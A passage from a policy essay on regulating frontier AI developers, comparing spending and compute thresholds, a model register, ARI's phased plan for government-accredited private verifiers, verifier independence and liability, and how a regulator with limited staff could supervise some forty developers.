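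The most obvious way a developer could try to avoid a spending test is by dividing its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be easy to spot among so few firms. But spending is a less precise measure than it seems. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, which excluded earlier research and experiments. A law would have to state which of these costs count, and officials would need access to the accounts.

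Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train strengthens the case for a spending test for the largest developers. Such a test would cover Anthropic whatever the size of its models, and company-wide duties would apply to all of them. The FRONTIER Act uses spending to choose a developer's tier but still ties the framework to models above the compute threshold, which leaves out the smaller models that a spending test with company-wide duties could cover.

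A spending test is much worse at catching a small developer. Suppose that two years ago the leading developers needed $100 million and 10^26 operations to build a model that gives a novice real help with a pathogen. At the estimated rates of progress in training methods and chips, a company with a yearly AI budget of $80 million could now match that capability with about $1.6 million and 2.8 × 10^24 operations. Its budget is far below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold. Its training run is also too small for the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier and for the EU's presumption of systemic risk, though the European Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

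Ball and Ramakrishnan write that they "do not have any very good answer" to this problem. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had such models, they suggest separate company-based rules for those firms. If the capability had spread more widely, they would spend public money on making important infrastructure harder to attack. In a note, they also consider covering any developer whose model clearly shows a highly dangerous capability, but they are wary of this because a developer that tested less would be less likely to find such a capability and so be covered.

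Officials also have to know a model exists before they can designate it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a confidential register that could give them this information. Developers would disclose how much computing power and data they used, what tests they ran and what they knew about the model's capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so suspending a registration could quickly stop lawful use.

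Hadfield and two colleagues first proposed such a register in 2023, with a threshold just above the largest model of the time. That threshold would miss the $80 million company. But registering a model costs much less than auditing it, so a regulator could reasonably set a lower threshold for the register than for any other requirement. The register would be least useful against criminals who download an open-weight model, since they have no reason to check whether it is registered.

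### Private verifiers

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has the most careful plan for delegation. Its August 2026 blueprint would cover developers that have trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the blueprint would let the regulator raise or lower the compute threshold.

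Examiners would assess each developer on five subjects: weapons such as pathogens and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act outside human control. In the first phase, the government would do all the examinations itself, and a dedicated team modelled on the Federal Reserve's would follow each developer's safety practices. In the second phase, each developer would also choose a government-accredited verifier for each subject. In the third, two private verifiers would examine each subject, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government.

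A subject would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified that there were enough accredited verifiers. In every phase, officials would continue to do some of the examinations and would decide whether a developer's framework was adequate. Verifiers would check whether the developer had followed it.

ARI expects government to run short of capacity to carry out all the examinations before it runs short of competence. The arithmetic supports this, within limits. Suppose each examination takes six specialists five weeks, and every developer has one a year in each of five subjects. Ten developers would need 50 examinations, or about 33 full-time officials. Forty developers would need 200 examinations and about 133 officials, more than the 110 available in the example. Even if those 110 did nothing else, they would need more than 14 months to complete one year's examinations.

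The second phase would not reduce this workload, because officials would still do their 200 examinations while private verifiers did another 200. Officials could compare the verifiers' findings with their own before relying on them, but a regulator already short of staff could not wait long for its workload to fall.

The third phase would free most of the officials. Officials might do 20 of the 400 examinations, which would take about 13 people. Private verifiers would need about 250 specialists to do the other 380. They could pay more than a government can, but would have to recruit from the same small pool.

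### Can a verifier afford to fail its client?

A verifier that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to please the developer. If it writes a harsh report, the developer can hire a more lenient competitor next time. Other developers may also avoid verifiers known for harsh reports.

In reply, ARI proposes that developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the verifiers. The rules would limit how much of a verifier's revenue could come from one developer, and would require verifiers and government examination teams to rotate. They would also restrict examiners' moves to jobs at developers they had examined. In the last phase, the developer would have no say over the second verifier. If the two verifiers' reports differed markedly, officials would investigate, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation.

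An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports several of these ideas. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in 2013 that these auditors reported 7 percent of plants above the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

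A second team could repeat the measurements that the auditors in Gujarat took. An AI verifier's judgment that a developer's monitoring is good enough is harder to check, so it would be harder to prove that the verifier had been dishonest or lazy. The Gujarat experiment also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether a central fund would help much if developers still chose their verifiers.

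ARI would supervise verifiers as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises the auditors of listed American companies. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed. The inspectors deliberately select riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but regular inspection has still not made careful auditing routine.

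A growing number of developers is bad for a public supervisor with a fixed staff, but it makes private verifiers easier to keep independent. The limit on how much of its revenue a verifier may earn from one developer is hard to apply when there are few developers. If only five developers pay equal fees and the limit is 20 percent, every verifier must work for all five or find a good deal of other business. A verifier with no other business would lose a fifth of its income if it lost one client. With forty developers, a verifier could work for twenty and lose only 5 percent of its income by offending one.

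The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let very large developers choose their own verifiers. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they still were. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the weakness and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to document any weaknesses they find.

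But the bill weakens that incentive by protecting verifiers from lawsuits. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. ARI would allow limited protection while officials were examining the same subject, and reduce it once public safety depended mainly on the verifiers. ARI's rule seems better, because a careless verifier does the most harm when nobody else is doing the same checks.

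An earlier proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), relies much more heavily on private bodies. It would let developers choose among competing, government-authorised private bodies. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Under ARI's plan, by contrast, passing an examination would never protect a developer from a lawsuit. Competition among the private bodies might produce better ways to check safety, but it might also reward whichever body was easiest to satisfy, a danger that Ball recognises and tries to guard against.

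Some of what a verification market needs now exists. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026 California's governor signed one law that sets up certification for independent AI evaluators and another that creates a register of AI auditors. Later that month President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that commits the companies to using independent external auditors. In August ARI had judged that no healthy market of verifiers existed, and these measures are too recent to have created one.

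### Forty developers and 150 officials

In the example, a tiered regulator could put 15 officials in each of the five largest developers, as many as the Federal Reserve once assigned to some of the largest firms it supervised. That would use 75 of the 110 officials and leave one for each of the other 35 developers. A regulator that supervised only developers spending at least $1 billion a year might cover ten companies with 11 officials each, leaving the other 30 with none.

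In ARI's last phase, the 13 officials who did examinations might work alongside 22 who inspected the verifiers and judged the developers' frameworks. The remaining 75 could again form teams of 15 at the five largest developers.

| Design | Officials at each of the top five | Officials at each of the other 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Tiers | 15 | 1 |
| Spending test that ten firms pass | 11 | 11 at five firms, none at 30 |
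| ARI's third phase | 15, plus private verifiers | Less than 1, plus private verifiers |

Delegation gives each smaller developer the equivalent of about six full-time private specialists, much more attention than the other designs provide, because it uses 400 people instead of 150. If the market supplied only 50 specialists, each developer would get little more than one, and the regulator would still have to do most of the examinations itself.

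Under all these designs, the regulator can closely monitor the dangers that appear first at the largest developers, such as rapid automation of AI research or a sudden advance in hacking. The dangers left to the lower tier mostly come from capabilities that get cheaper to develop over time. For example, many of the 35 smaller firms will be able to build a model that gives as much help with a pathogen as leading models did two years earlier. Some of these firms will protect their model weights badly, and others will publish theirs. The lower tier could also include the laboratory that spends $12 billion and has no revenue, whose unreleased models might be as advanced as any in the top five.

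One official cannot follow a company closely, but a small team can test a model. Testing one model from each of the 35 smaller developers would occupy about 23 of the 35 officials for a year if each test took 30 person-weeks. The other 12 could read filings and investigate incidents. Officials would need legal access to unreleased models. Rules for the lower tier would then be based mainly on developers' models, while the regulator would supervise each top-tier company as a whole.

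If a test showed that a developer's model had a dangerous capability, the regulator would need a power like the European Central Bank's to move that developer into the top tier at once. It could staff the new team with three people from each of the five existing teams. The newcomer would have 15 supervisors, and the five largest developers would still have 12 each.
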